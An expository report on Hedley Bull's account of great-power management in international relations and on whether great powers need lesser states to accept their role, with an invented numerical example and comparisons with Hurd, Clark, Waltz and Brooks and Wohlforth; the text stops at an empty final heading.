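# Great-power management and its dependence on acceptance by lesser states

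## Great powers and international order in Hedley Bull's account

In great-power management, the strongest states uphold order among all states, partly through their dealings with one another and partly through their influence over the rest. The idea is associated above all with Hedley Bull (1932–1985), an Australian scholar of international relations, and his book *The Anarchical Society* (1977). Bull was a leading figure of the English School, whose theorists study world politics as a society with rules as well as a contest of power. He thought that great powers could manage international order only if enough other states regarded their special role as legitimate.

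*Remembering Hedley* (Bell and Thatcher, 2008) collects memoirs by people close to Bull, who recall that he headed the arms control research unit at the British Foreign Office during the Cold War and later wrote much of *The Anarchical Society* as a professor in Canberra. His wife, Mary Bull, traces one of his lasting convictions to John Anderson, his philosophy teacher in Sydney, who held that any society is a collection of competing interests and that the main task of government is to find compromises that promote the interests its members share. States have no government above them, so someone or something else has to find those compromises among them.

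"Anarchical" in the book's title means only this absence of government. States form an international system as soon as they have regular dealings with one another. Wilson (1999) explains in a review of *The Anarchical Society* that they form an international society when they also share rules and institutions. Humphreys (2017) stresses in *Bull's Political Vision* that Bull saw international society as only one of three elements of world politics, with a precarious foothold. The other two were the struggle for power among states and the loyalties and conflicts that cut across borders.

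Bull defined international order as a pattern of relations that sustains the basic goals of the society of states: its own survival, the independence of its members, and peace. He put the society's survival above the independence of any particular state, which could be sacrificed, as when larger powers agreed on spheres of influence or turned a small country into a buffer. A lesser state (any state that is not a great power) could therefore lose a good deal under an order that was working well.

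Bull named five institutions that maintain this order: the balance of power, international law, diplomacy, war and the great powers. By "institution" he meant a settled practice, with or without an organisation behind it. War is included because states sometimes fight to enforce a rule or to stop one state from overrunning the rest. Little (2014) argues in *Hedley Bull's The Anarchical Society* that the balance of power has a privileged position because it helps to create the conditions in which the other four can operate.

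Astrov (2016), in *Great Power Management*, points out that Bull took four of his five institutions of international society from the common vocabulary of diplomacy, but that it is far from obvious what the fifth, "management" by great powers, refers to in practice. Astrov finds an earlier use of the word in a remark by Lord Castlereagh, Britain's foreign secretary at the time of the Congress of Vienna, the peace conference of 1814–15 that followed the Napoleonic wars. Castlereagh recommended a procedure that let the great powers keep control by "concert and management" while treating the smaller states with respect and "without openly assuming authority to their exclusion". Cui and Buzan (2016), in *Great power management in international society*, trace the practice back to the eighteenth century and argue that its functions, and the grounds on which others have found it legitimate, have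 changed a good deal since.

### What makes a power great

Bull (1977) begins *The Great Powers and International Order*, the ninth chapter of his book, by defining great powers partly by force and partly by belief. As Morris (2011) summarises the definition in *How Great is Britain?*, a great power is in the first rank of military strength, other states recognise it as having certain special rights and duties, and its own leaders and people see it the same way.

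*Contemporary Great Power Relations*, an exchange between scholars, lists the rights of great powers as spheres of influence, privileged positions in international organisations and the role of setting the diplomatic agenda. The matching duties are to manage crises, show restraint towards other great powers, and lead on problems that threaten international society as a whole.

Bull's definition of a great power includes recognition because a right, unlike an ability, depends on others. A state can find out whether it is able to block a peace settlement by trying, but whether it has a right to do so depends on how other states respond, particularly whether they treat its objection as normal procedure or as sabotage. By this definition, Germany in 1940 was not a great power despite its first-rate armed forces, because its leaders acknowledged no duty to the society of states and few governments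 outside its alliances granted it any right to manage Europe.

*What is 'a Great Power'?* (1988) leaves out the social half of Bull's definition, rejecting formal recognition and "responsible" behaviour as requirements. It defines a great power as a state whose reputation for existing or latent military strength no other state significantly surpasses. This definition also depends on what other states believe, but they need only think a country strong, whereas Bull required them to think it entitled to a special part in common affairs. The choice of definition affects which states count as great powers. Morris, applying Bull's test to Britain, finds its credentials as a great power far stronger than people commonly appreciate.

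The rival definition makes it easier to test Bull's account. If recognition is part of what "great power" means, then great powers need recognition by definition, and no evidence could count against the claim. Wilson makes a broader complaint of this kind, that Bull built his definitions so that the world was bound to fit them. A researcher can avoid the problem by asking whether a state with first-rank military force can keep order among states that do not regard its role as rightful, since definitions alone do not settle that question.

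### How great powers can serve order

Wilson quotes Bull as deriving the great powers' contribution to order from "the sheer facts of inequality of power" between states. If all states were equally strong, none could be sure of the outcome of a quarrel without fighting. Where strength is very uneven, many disputes never start, because the weaker side knows it would lose. According to Bull, great powers can add to this effect by deliberate policy in two ways: by managing their relations with one another in the interest of order, and by exploiting their preponderance over all other states.

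Great powers manage their relations with one another partly by preserving the general balance, so that no single state can dictate to the rest. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against each other's missiles, which left both countries exposed to retaliation and with little hope of winning a nuclear war. Great powers can also avoid crises or bring them under control. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet government withdrew its missiles from the island and the American government promised not to invade. The two governments set up a direct line between their capitals the following year. Great powers can also limit wars that do break out. In October 1973 the two superpowers jointly sponsored a Security Council resolution for a ceasefire between Israel and its Arab opponents, but they remained rivals, and within days the United States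 put its forces on alert over a possible Soviet intervention.

All of this mostly concerns the great powers themselves, though lesser states benefit because they would suffer in a general war. Great powers affect lesser states more directly when they exploit their preponderance. In the simplest case, one great power uses its local strength to keep its neighbours in order. Bull's example was Soviet control of Eastern Europe, which he thought had kept territorial disputes between Poland and East Germany, or Hungary and Romania, from surfacing in politics. Wilson, writing after the Soviet collapse, wondered whether those disputes had come back. On the whole they had not. Germany confirmed its border with Poland by treaty in 1990, and Hungary and Romania signed a treaty of good relations in 1996. The later calm could mean that four decades of enforced silence had let the claims die, or that the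 disputes had needed less suppression than Bull supposed.

Great powers can extend the same method by respecting each other's spheres of influence. When Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 to end its government's reforms, the United States protested but did not intervene. Its restraint spared Europe a war between the superpowers but left the Czechs and Slovaks under Soviet domination. Finally, great powers can act jointly towards other states. Washington and Moscow together worked out the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which all states but five are expected to forgo nuclear weapons.

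Astrov doubts that great-power management is a separate institution. When great powers manage their relations with one another, he argues, they do nothing distinguishable from maintaining the balance of power. When they exploit their preponderance over lesser states, international society starts to resemble the world of the realists, who explain politics among states by the distribution of material strength. The objection is serious, and Bull's reply has to rest on the element of right. Soviet tanks in Prague and a policeman on his beat both exploit preponderance, but they differ in whether the people subject to them regard the role as proper. If lesser states never regard the great powers' role as proper, Astrov's objection succeeds.

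Bull cautioned that his catalogue described what great powers can do for order, not what they usually do or ought to do. Wilson could not see what this clarified, but it protects Bull's account from an easy objection. Great powers start wars, provoke crises and bully their neighbours, which would refute the claim that they are reliable guardians of order, but Bull did not make that claim. In 1980 he himself sharply criticised both superpowers on these grounds. Humphreys adds that Bull's assessments of the institutions were provisional, made for what Bull repeatedly called "the present time", and that later readers are free to revise them.

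### Dominance, hegemony and primacy

Bull classified a great power's relations with weaker neighbours as dominance, hegemony or primacy, according to the role of force. Dominance, in Wilson's summary of the scheme, is the habitual use of force against lesser states without regard to their sovereignty. American policy in the Caribbean and Central America early in the twentieth century fits this description. US Marines occupied Haiti from 1915 to 1934 and were in Nicaragua for most of the same period. Under hegemony, the great power uses or threatens force, but not habitually. The Soviet Union did this in Eastern Europe, where it sent in troops in 1956 and 1968 but otherwise maintained the formalities of sovereign equality. Under primacy, the great power leads and others follow without any threat of force or breach of their sovereignty, as with the United States and its NATO allies.

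Later writers use "primacy" and "hegemony" very differently from Bull. He used "primacy" for leadership without coercion and "hegemony" for control with troops held in reserve. Clark (2011), in *Hegemony in international society*, reserves "primacy" for material power and uses "hegemony" for a legitimate practice that also gives the leading state a social kind of power. Part of their apparent disagreement is therefore verbal. In *Towards an English School Theory of Hegemony*, Clark observes that Bull seemed to reject any notion of a legitimate hegemony, yet he builds his own theory by analogy with the role of the great powers, which Bull did think could be legitimate. "Material preponderance" is a safer term than either for superior force and resources, regardless of how others view them.

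### Acceptance, acquiescence and consent

Bull's scale from dominance to primacy tracks a great power's use of force, so it does not show whether lesser states consider its role legitimate. Lesser states may go along without being forced because they regard the role as rightful, which is acceptance, or because they think it wrongful but expect resistance to do them too much harm, which is acquiescence. Acceptance in this sense means that states believe the role is rightful, whether or not they are right.

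Acceptance and acquiescence usually look the same from outside, since in both cases the weaker state does what the stronger one wants. The difference shows when resistance becomes less risky. In 1989 it became clear that Soviet troops would no longer rescue the communist governments of Eastern Europe, and most of those governments fell before the end of the year. Much of the earlier quiet had evidently been acquiescence, at least among the population. The rulers may have accepted Soviet dominance, since they owed their positions to Moscow. Theorists who write that "states" accept something therefore need to specify whose beliefs they mean.

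Formal consent, such as a signature or a vote, is also distinct from acceptance, because states can consent to an arrangement they do not accept. *Great Powers in the Changing International Order* opens with the San Francisco conference of 1945, where smaller states objected to the veto that the great powers claimed in the new Security Council, failed to narrow it, and signed the United Nations Charter anyway. Castlereagh had earlier sought this kind of consent, writing that his procedure would win from the smaller states "a sort of sanction", which they could not easily withhold, for what the great powers meant to do in any case. Acceptance can also exist without formal consent. The North Atlantic Treaty gives the United States no greater vote than Iceland, yet America's allies have for long periods treated its leadership as normal.

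Treaties, votes and quiet spheres of influence are therefore weak evidence of acceptance. What lesser states do when they could safely do otherwise would be better evidence. In testable form, Bull's claim is that great powers can go on managing international order only while enough other states regard their special role as rightful. In his account, they maintain this acceptance by showing restraint, not openly claiming superior rank, and responding in some way to demands for just change.

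## Why managing order is said to require acceptance

Bull reaches this claim at the end of his chapter on the great powers, after defining them and listing what they can do for order. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. States are very unequal in strength, and great powers can use this inequality to uphold order.
2. No government stands above states, and most states reject the idea that some of them rank above others.
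3. A great power that manages order claims special rights in matters that concern everyone, such as how a war should end.
4. Other states will resent and obstruct these rights if they look like a claim to rule.
5. Force alone cannot overcome obstruction from too many states at once.
6. Great powers can therefore manage order only if enough other states accept their role.

Wilson quotes Bull as writing that "international society is based on the rejection of a hierarchical ordering of states". Great powers that spelled out their special rights would, in Bull's words, cause "more antagonism than the international order could support". This implies that an order can tolerate some antagonism. Bull thought the great powers needed the approval of enough governments, though not of every one, and he did not say how many would be enough.

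The conclusion depends most on the claim that force cannot overcome widespread obstruction. If a great power could hold down any number of resentful neighbours with little strain, it could manage them even though they still disliked hierarchy. Bull therefore needs to explain what acceptance achieves that force cannot, or can achieve only with more strain than a great power can bear.

### Bull's conditions for keeping acceptance

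Great powers can lose acceptance, so they have to keep earning it. Clark's 2008 Ankara lecture, *World Order and Hegemony as an Institution of International Society*, lists four things that theorists of international society have thought central to keeping acceptance. Great powers should not make their special rights too explicit, should follow their own rules, should satisfy demands for just change, and should co-opt secondary powers where necessary. The list closely follows the end of Bull's chapter.

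Great powers have to keep quiet about the full extent of their privileges because other states think of themselves as equals. A small state can accept that Washington's opinion counts for more than its own, but by signing a treaty that made this permanent, it would give up its equal standing, and its government would have to defend that decision at home.

Clark requires great powers to follow their own rules, which is stricter than Bull's requirement that they avoid conspicuously disorderly acts. The reason for both requirements is that a great power justifies its privileges by the order it provides, and it weakens that justification whenever it visibly causes disorder. If it mediates border disputes in a region and then annexes a neighbour's province, the other governments there will be warier of its next offer to mediate. Bull's word "conspicuously" makes the condition more realistic, since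 great powers often break rules and many breaches meet little protest. But it also makes the condition harder to test, because a researcher who judges how conspicuous a breach was by how angrily others reacted will always find that conspicuous breaches reduce acceptance.

Acceptance depends partly on just change, because order protects the existing distribution of territory, wealth and weapons, which many lesser states think is unjust. When Bull was writing, they were demanding better terms of trade and an end to white minority rule in southern Africa. If great powers only defended existing arrangements, the states that lost by those arrangements would have little reason to see great-power management as rightful. Bull required great powers to meet only some of these demands, because the demands conflict and some would threaten order. States also disagree about which demands are just. *Unpacking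 the politics of great power responsibility* treats great-power responsibility as something that states negotiate, resist and contest as well as agree on, so a great power can believe it has met its obligations while other states think it has done little to meet them.

Secondary powers need separate attention because they can obstruct more effectively than most states, and weaker states may rally behind them. Giving them a part in managing their region gives them a stake in its success, but it also creates new grievances. A special role for India in South Asia might please Delhi, but Pakistan would have to accept another state ranked above it. Such a role is also hard to reconcile with discretion about rank, because a secondary power will usually want written recognition of its higher status.

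### A privilege that works while partly unstated

Wilson finds it paradoxical that inequality of power should contribute to order while open acknowledgement of the inequality undermines order. Both can be true, because an open claim to superior rank gives weaker states something new to resist and adds little to the deterrent effect of superior strength, which they already recognize. The smaller delegations at Vienna, for example, knew which armies had beaten Napoleon without Castlereagh having to tell them.

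When a great power's privilege is left unstated, a lesser state can also give way without conceding a principle. If it yields over the terms of a ceasefire, it can call its decision prudent or generous and keep the right to refuse next time, which a written rule would not allow. Humphreys counts Bull's appreciation of informal norms and understandings among the insights that remain relevant forty years on.

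A more serious difficulty is that if nobody states the full extent of the great powers' role, it is unclear what lesser states have accepted. A great power may believe that it has a right to remove hostile governments nearby, while its neighbours think they have agreed only to let it chair peace conferences. Both sides can hold these beliefs for years, until a crisis. The great power's duties are just as vague, so they are hard to enforce. Zala's *Great power management and ambiguous order in nineteenth century international society* examines a related ambiguity about which states held great-power status while the role of manager was becoming an institution.

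A sceptic could go further and argue that if lesser states would withdraw their acceptance on seeing the privileges written down, perhaps they never accepted them and only avoided looking at them closely. Bull wrote that great powers cannot make the "full" extent of their position explicit. This partly answers the objection, because it leaves room for some openly acknowledged privileges, such as the veto in the Security Council. But he does not say how much of the great powers' role lesser states must understand before their attitude to it counts as acceptance.

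### Three reasons to comply

Ian Hurd, an American political scientist, explains obedience in a way that could support Bull's claim about the limits of force. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, Hurd (1999) writes that an actor might obey a rule because it fears punishment, because it thinks obeying serves its own interests, or because it believes the rule is legitimate and ought to be obeyed. His term "legitimacy" matches "acceptance" as used here.

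A state that obeys from fear watches the enforcer and cares about the rule only as a guide to what will be punished. An order that rests on coercion should therefore need heavy spending on surveillance and enforcement, and compliance should be poor whenever the enforcer is not watching. Hurd adds that coercion breeds resentment, so each use of it makes unforced compliance less likely. Coercion also works badly for tasks that need initiative or enthusiasm. For example, an air force that can destroy a reactor cannot make another country's customs officers search cargo carefully for centrifuge parts.

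Self-interest produces more willing compliance than coercion. Coercion leaves a state worse off than it was before the threat, whereas a self-interested state complies because doing so is its best available option. But it keeps recalculating, and its loyalty ends when the benefits stop or a better offer arrives. Hurd defines self-interest narrowly, as a habit of judging every rule and relationship by its payoff. All actors pursue interests of some kind, so if any purposeful behaviour counted as self-interested, nothing a state did could count against the theory.

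Legitimacy works through what Hurd calls internalisation, in which a state adopts an outside standard as part of how it understands its own interests. Compliance then becomes habitual, and a breach needs special justification. Hurd therefore rejects a popular test of legitimacy, whether states obey a rule against their interests, because a state that has internalised a rule no longer sees a conflict between the rule and its interests. He argues that legitimacy takes more resources to establish than coercion but requires less enforcement in the long run.

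This supports Bull only up to a point. Hurd quotes the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, who wrote that "legitimacy is not indispensable to all control" but that lacking it puts controllers at a serious disadvantage. Hurd also thinks that most social structures begin in coercion or self-interest and may acquire legitimacy later, as perhaps all modern liberal democracies did. A great power that won its position by war could therefore come to hold it by acceptance, but it would need some other means of control until then.

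Hurd's theory also needs an extra step to apply to great powers. His main case is the norm of sovereignty, under which states should not intervene in each other's affairs. This norm protects weak states, so it is easy to see why they would internalise it. To accept the special role of great powers, weak states must regard their own lesser influence as proper, which is harder to internalise. Hurd also treats each state as a single actor that can feel obliged to follow a legitimate rule, an assumption he admits is contentious. It hides differences between rulers and populations, such as those that became visible in Eastern Europe in 1989.

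Fear, self-interest and legitimacy are hard to tell apart as motives for compliance. Hurd considers five methods and concedes that none gives a compelling answer. High rates of compliance are consistent with all three motives. Leaders' explanations of why they complied may be self-serving. Their excuses for breaking a rule show that they feel a need to justify themselves, but the excuses may be lip service. Other powerful actors who defend an institution under threat may believe in it or may be protecting an investment. The fifth method, a version of which Hurd adopts, is to work out what the world would look like if each motive were dominant and compare the results with what states do. He thinks the same difficulty faces anyone who assumes that states obey from fear or self-interest, so neither motive should be the default explanation.

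### Material preponderance and hegemony

Clark extends Bull's reasoning from a group of great powers to a single dominant state. In his 2008 lecture, he credited the United States with about a quarter of the world's economic activity and half of its military spending. These figures measure only material preponderance. Clark defines hegemony as "a status bestowed by others" in return for special responsibilities, so a state cannot acquire it alone.

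*Towards an English School Theory of Hegemony* points out that international society has repeatedly given the great powers a special role as a group, reportedly because this simplifies international life and gives it some central direction. If states can make an institution out of inequality when several of them hold most of the power, they may also be able to do so when one holds it. The paper adds that this would be no more paradoxical than counting war as an institution, which the English School already does.

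*Hegemony in International Society by Ian Clark* (Buzan 2012) explains that most classical English School writers disagreed because they thought international society could exist only within a balance of power. In their view, a state that escaped the balance could dictate to the others, and an empire would replace their society. Buzan sides with Clark, whose theory lets the English School describe a world that is already partly hierarchical. He also warns that "legitimate" does not imply approval, since colonialism and slavery were once accepted institutions too.

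Buzan reports that Clark sees the United States mainly as a hegemon within a coalition, with a much weaker claim to lead the whole world. Japan and Iran, for example, differ on whether to accept American leadership. Anyone who argues that a great power needs "enough" acceptance therefore has to specify which states must give it, because a great power might have plenty among allies who would have cooperated anyway and very little among the states it most needs to manage.

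Morris, in *From 'Peace by Dictation' to International Organisation*, follows Clark in saying that great powers receive recognition from one another as well as from lesser states. Great powers are too evenly matched to coerce each other easily, so they can hardly act together without some mutual acceptance. They have more choice in how they deal with lesser states. Some theorists think superior capability is enough to make the weak comply, while Hurd and Clark think hierarchy lasts only if the weak regard it as legitimate.

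Morris finds a similar range of views among the American, British and Soviet leaders who planned the peace during the Second World War. Franklin Roosevelt began with the idea of a "peace by dictation" by the great powers. By mid-1944 the three governments had come to believe, to varying degrees, that they also needed other states to recognise their leadership. They reached this view when their armed forces were stronger than ever, which suggests that they saw limits to what force could do. They never tried to lead without that recognition, so their change of mind shows only what they expected to happen.

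Clark's view of American power supports a weaker claim than Bull's. He said in 2008 that an accepted American hegemony did not exist and that states would have to build one. Yet international society had survived nearly two decades of American preponderance since the Cold War without a war between great powers. In his account, the world lacked the ability to mobilise states against shared problems such as climate change and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. This suggests that a minimum of order can persist without an accepted hegemon, while tasks that depend on willing help go undone. Older habits of cooperation or the other great powers may have sustained that minimum.

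Neither Bull nor Clark treats acceptance as a substitute for strength. Clark considers legitimacy a part of power. Hurrell (2002), in his foreword to the third edition of *The Anarchical Society*, notes that Bull always tied the relevance of norms to the distribution of material power. A state with no army and a small economy could not do what Bull expected of a great power, even if every other state admired it.

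### A worked example

Some numbers invented for this report illustrate how Bull's conclusion depends on the cost of using force. They do not describe any actual great power.

Suppose a great power manages 100 lesser states and the resulting order is worth 120 to it. Policing a state that accepts its role costs 0.2, mostly for diplomacy and monitoring, while policing one that resists costs 4. If *a* is the share of states that accept, the total cost is 100 × [0.2*a* + 4(1 − *a*)], or 400 − 380*a*. If no states accept, the great power spends 400 on an order worth 120; if all accept, it spends 20. It breaks even when 400 − 380*a* equals 120, at *a* ≈ 0.74, so it needs at least 74 states to accept.

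Now suppose that policing a resister costs only 1, perhaps because surveillance has become cheap. The total cost is then 100 − 80*a*, which never exceeds 100, so the manager has a surplus of 20 even if every lesser state rejects its management. Full acceptance would raise that surplus to 100.

The last case keeps policing cheap but drops the assumption that order has a fixed value. Perhaps the great power wants lesser states to share intelligence, send peacekeepers and inspect cargo, and only accepting states do this properly. Order is then worth 120*a*, and the manager breaks even when 120*a* equals 100 − 80*a*, at *a* = 0.5. The manager again needs acceptance because force, though still cheap, no longer gets it what it wants.

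| Cost of policing a resister | Value of order to the manager | Total cost | Share of accepting states needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 400 − 380*a* | about 0.74 |
| 1 | 120 | 100 − 80*a* | none |
| 1 | 120*a* | 100 − 80*a* | 0.5 |

When the value of order is fixed at 120, the manager needs some acceptance only if policing a resister costs more than 1.2. The share that must accept rises with this cost, to about 0.44 at a cost of 2 and 0.74 at a cost of 4. A small change in technology or military skill could therefore mean that one manager needs acceptance and another does not, whether the manager is a great power or a hypothetical AI system.

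The example has so far ignored what a great power gives up to win acceptance. Restraint means forgoing some gains, and allowing just change means losing some advantages. When policing takes few resources and the value of order is fixed, the manager is 80 better off under universal acceptance than under universal resistance. If the concessions needed to win acceptance would leave it worse off by more than 80, it does better by using force. A great power in this position could fully understand Bull's conditions and still decide not to meet them.

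The example leaves out several things that matter to Bull. It counts all states equally, though a strong secondary power can obstruct far more than an island with no army. It also keeps *a* fixed, whereas Hurd expects coercion to reduce willing compliance over time. A manager that starts just above break-even and relies on force might therefore raise its costs above what order is worth to it. A state that complies only for its own benefit might also need as little policing as one that accepts the manager's role, so theories based on interest offer an alternative explanation. Acceptance has a distinct advantage only if it lasts when the benefits fall.

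### Three readings of the claim

"Great powers need acceptance to manage order" can mean at least three different things, and evidence against one meaning may not touch the others.

The claim that managing order requires acceptance could be true by definition. If "management" means exercising a role that others recognise as rightful, then nobody can manage without acceptance. Clark's statement that hegemony rests on recognition is true in this sense, because he defines hegemony that way. A critic of this reading would have to show that the definition does not fit how Bull used "management". There is some evidence that it does not, since he counted Soviet control of Eastern Europe as a contribution to order. If coercion can contribute to order in his account, acceptance cannot be part of the meaning of every such contribution.

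Bull's wording fits a causal reading better. He warned that open hierarchy would create more antagonism than order could support, which is a prediction about what states would do. On this reading, management fails once acceptance falls below some level. A single clear case of a great power keeping a large group of states at peace for a long time, although most of them rejected its role, would refute this. A researcher would need evidence other than disobedience that the states rejected that role, such as private records or what governments did once they were safe.

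The Soviet bloc, which lasted four decades, is an obvious candidate for an order that survived without acceptance. A defender of Bull could reply that its rulers accepted Soviet control even if much of the population did not, or that a regional bloc is not international society as a whole. The defender could also point out that the bloc collapsed, but every international order ends eventually. Unless the theory specifies how soon an unaccepted order should fail, no surviving order can count against it.

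The weakest reading is that acceptance lets a great power manage order with fewer resources. The most direct support is Hurd's claim that legitimacy reduces the resources needed for enforcement in the long run. Goodhart (2021), in *Perils of Legitimacy*, argues that the way a leading state justifies its position affects both how far its order can expand without coercion and which issues are most likely to provoke dissent. The choice of justification therefore makes management harder in some ways and easier in others. To refute this reading, a researcher would have to show that accepted and unaccepted managers use about the same resources to maintain the same amount of order, or that winning acceptance usually takes more resources than it saves.

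The causal reading is closer than it looks to the reading that acceptance only makes management cheaper. In the worked example, when policing a resister costs 4, acceptance only saves money, yet management fails without it because the manager cannot afford the policing. Bull's claim could therefore hold for a great power with limited means or opponents that are expensive to police, and fail for one that can coerce cheaply. This claim is weaker than "only if", but Hurd's mechanism can support it.

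### Astrov's objection and Clark's reply

All three readings assume that great-power management is separate from the balance of power and from plain preponderance. Astrov thinks it amounts to only one or the other, and he traces this to the English School's refusal to understand international society by analogy with the inside of a state. Bull says that great powers hold their position partly by right. Inside a state, a right to direct others would be a right to rule. Bull cannot call it that without turning the great powers into a kind of government, so he describes their role through specifically international practices, which Astrov thinks leaves nothing distinctive about great-power management.

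The part of the objection about relations among great powers is easier to answer. A balance of power can exist between states that never speak to each other. The direct line set up between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis gave the two governments a better chance of controlling the next crisis without altering the balance between them. Great powers can also agree on goals that have little to do with their relative strength. Cui and Buzan's history of great-power management includes its evolution from traditional to non-traditional security.

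Clark distinguishes material preponderance from hegemony, and as Buzan puts Clark's view, a state can easily have the first without the second. If acceptance by lesser states changes what a preponderant state can achieve, or how much it must spend, then the distribution of strength does not fully explain management.

Astrov reads Clark differently, drawing on Clark's 2007 book to argue that the consent behind the great powers' joint role comes only from the great powers themselves. That would make them nearly sovereign over everyone else, which brings back the comparison with a state that Bull wanted to avoid. It would also mean that their role does not depend on acceptance by lesser states. In his 2008 lecture, however, Clark describes hegemony as resting on recognition by others and calls for accommodation "on the part of the rest". He even says that recognition by states is no longer enough,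 because international institutions must now also answer to a wider public.

Astrov also considers a distinct meaning of "management", which he takes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In seventeenth-century Europe, "police" came to mean the methods by which a state increased its forces while preserving good order. Governments wanted good police in other states too, since a badly run neighbour could upset the European balance. Management in this sense means shaping how other states govern themselves, which differs from both balancing and brute preponderance. Astrov objects that such administrators need not be great powers. States often pass this work to private agencies, and non-governmental organisations increasingly decide which problems need attention. Friedmann's doctoral dissertation traces a related change, in which being responsible became a character trait that helped to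 redefine great powers outside the European legal order where the idea began.

Testing Clark's reply to Astrov requires comparing great powers that are similarly dominant but differ in how far others accept them. The United States and the Soviet Union in Cold War Europe come fairly close to meeting these conditions. The Soviet Union twice sent in troops to keep allied governments in line. When France left NATO's integrated military command in 1966 and told American forces to leave, they did. The contrast favours Clark, but West European governments also wanted American protection against the Soviet Union, so self-interest could explain much of their cooperation.

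## Theories that give acceptance a smaller place

Weaker states may cooperate with stronger ones for several reasons besides acceptance, including protection. *Great Powers*, a textbook chapter from 2011, groups the main theories of great-power relations by whether they stress the special functions great powers perform, the number of great powers, or their rise and decline. Bull is among the theorists who stress functions. Theorists who assign great powers a function that involves directing other states' affairs have to explain why those states should tolerate it. Theorists who stress the number of great powers, or their rise and decline, can leave that question aside because neither depends on anyone's approval.

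### Capability without recognition

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, gave the best-known account of this kind in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). His structural realism explains how states behave by the absence of a government above them and the large differences in their capabilities. He ranks states by population and territory, resources, economic capacity, military strength, political stability and competence. Nick Bisley points out in *Great Powers in the Changing International Order* that a state has to score well on every item, so a superb army alone will not make it a great power. None of these items is a right, and a state can hold this rank without anyone's recognition.

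Waltz still expected great powers to manage common affairs. He reasoned that a very large state has so much at stake in the world that it will sometimes act for the sake of the whole system and contribute more than its share. The fewer the great powers, the more each gains by acting, and he thought two was the best number. Bull would expect management to break down if lesser states came to regard the superpowers' role as wrongful while capabilities stayed the same, but nothing in Waltz's theory implies that it would.

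Waltz was also less hopeful than Bull about what great powers could gain by behaving well. He argued that unbalanced power alarms other states even if the state holding it behaves considerately, so they will arm or form alliances against it. Germany and Japan were rich enough to do this after the Soviet collapse, but they remained American allies and armed only modestly for decades. Waltz answered that his theory could predict that a new balance would form but not how soon, which makes the prediction hard to refute.

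States evidently consider more than strength, but this gives Bull's argument only limited support, because a government can judge a great power's intentions without any view about its rights. In Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory, states resist whichever power looks most dangerous, judging by its size, distance, offensive weapons and apparent aims. Restraint would then reduce resistance by reducing fear. A finding that restrained great powers meet less opposition would count against Waltz, but it would not show that other states had accepted their role.

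### What lost legitimacy costs a leading state

Brooks and Wohlforth, in *World Out of Balance* (2008), share Waltz's emphasis on material strength but draw the opposite conclusion about balancing. They think the United States was so far ahead that other states would lose too much by opposing it. Stuenkel (2015) describes this as a claim about a threshold, beyond which the usual constraints of the international system largely stop applying to the leading state's security policy. The argument therefore implies little about a world in which a rival has narrowed the gap.

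In their chapter on legitimacy, Brooks and Wohlforth concede much of Bull's argument. They argue that an illegitimate leader would have to commit large resources to policies that a legitimate one could carry out easily, and that its hegemony would probably be short. They object to the further claim that a leader must follow established rules closely or lose its legitimacy, calling this claim "not so much wrong as overstated".

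The argument depends on a distinction between specific and general costs. When a leader breaks a rule, it faces a specific cost if other states withhold help with that action, because it then has to bribe or coerce them. General costs arise if states begin to doubt the leader's whole role, no longer comply out of habit and perhaps build alternative institutions. Bull's claim mainly concerns general costs. A great power can usually fight one unpopular war despite resistance, but it cannot manage order if other states go on to resist everything else it does.

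Brooks and Wohlforth expect little spread, partly because a powerful state can help to create the beliefs that are supposed to constrain it. They draw on Wilhelm Grewe's history of international law, which describes how Spain, France and Britain each rewrote settled rules at the height of their power. After 1830 Britain spent decades building a new legal regime against the slave trade, relying heavily on hard power. A leading state can often do without a rule, while other states would suffer more from having none, so they settle for the rule it prefers. In 1945 President Truman claimed the resources of the continental shelf next to American waters, in clear violation of existing law. The claim became customary law within about five years because so many coastal states stood to gain from making the same one.

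Some breaches also damage legitimacy more than others. Many trade rules have become habitual because states trade every day. States rarely use force against each other, so the rules on force rest on few precedents, and each new case is different enough to dispute. Other governments may treat a single breach in an emergency as an exception. Henry Kissinger and other former American officials accepted that the United States might occasionally have to strike first, but they criticised the Bush administration for making preventive war a formal doctrine in 2002. Their criticism closely resembles Bull's warning against making special rights too explicit.

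Finally, a leader can repair some of the damage. NATO attacked Serbia over Kosovo in 1999 without authorisation from the Security Council, and most governments doubted its legal arguments. Russia rushed paratroopers to the airport at Pristina. Once Serbian forces had left Kosovo, the Council authorised a NATO presence there, and many observers came to think the war illegal but legitimate. Brooks and Wohlforth suggest that a leader can make such an outcome more likely by supplying benefits to others, consulting its allies and visibly recommitting itself to other rules.

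Their evidence on the International Criminal Court is more mixed. The United States opposed the court and persuaded more than 75 countries, about half of them members of the court, to promise not to hand over American citizens to it without American consent. Some 45 other countries refused, and roughly half of those lost American military aid. Brooks and Wohlforth call the result a stalemate. The United States obtained many signatures, but a government that signs to keep its military aid may be acquiescing rather than accepting the American position.

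A similar doubt applies to Brooks and Wohlforth's main evidence against general costs, which is that other states did not abandon the wider order after the rule-breaking of 2001 to 2006. The World Trade Organization had 149 members by 2007, and Russia was trying to join. They also cite research that found little relation between earlier anti-American feeling in a country and whether its government supported the Iraq war. But a state that resents American privileges may stay in the trade system because leaving would ruin its exporters. Five or six years is also a short test, especially since they expect an established order to absorb many breaches before it weakens. China later founded a development bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and Britain joined it in 2015 over American objections. But China had become much richer by then, which explains these events at least as well as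 lost legitimacy does.

*Legitimacy, hypocrisy, and the social structure of unipolarity* (2012) begins by observing that the United States has been frustrated in many of its policies despite having no equal. That alone does not show that a lack of legitimacy was the cause. According to a symposium on *World Out of Balance* (2011) in the *Cambridge Review of International Affairs*, Brooks and Wohlforth trace any constraints on American power to sources outside the international system.

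The better reply to Brooks and Wohlforth comes from their own list of remedies. Consulting allies, offering reciprocal benefits and reaffirming rules are forms of restraint, and a leader that must practise them to recover its legitimacy is under much the same constraint that Bull described. Brooks and Wohlforth add that strength makes these remedies easier to carry out. Bull's requirement of acceptance remains largely intact, but a strong state can fail to meet his conditions more often, and recover more easily, than he implied.

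### Leaders that supply what others need

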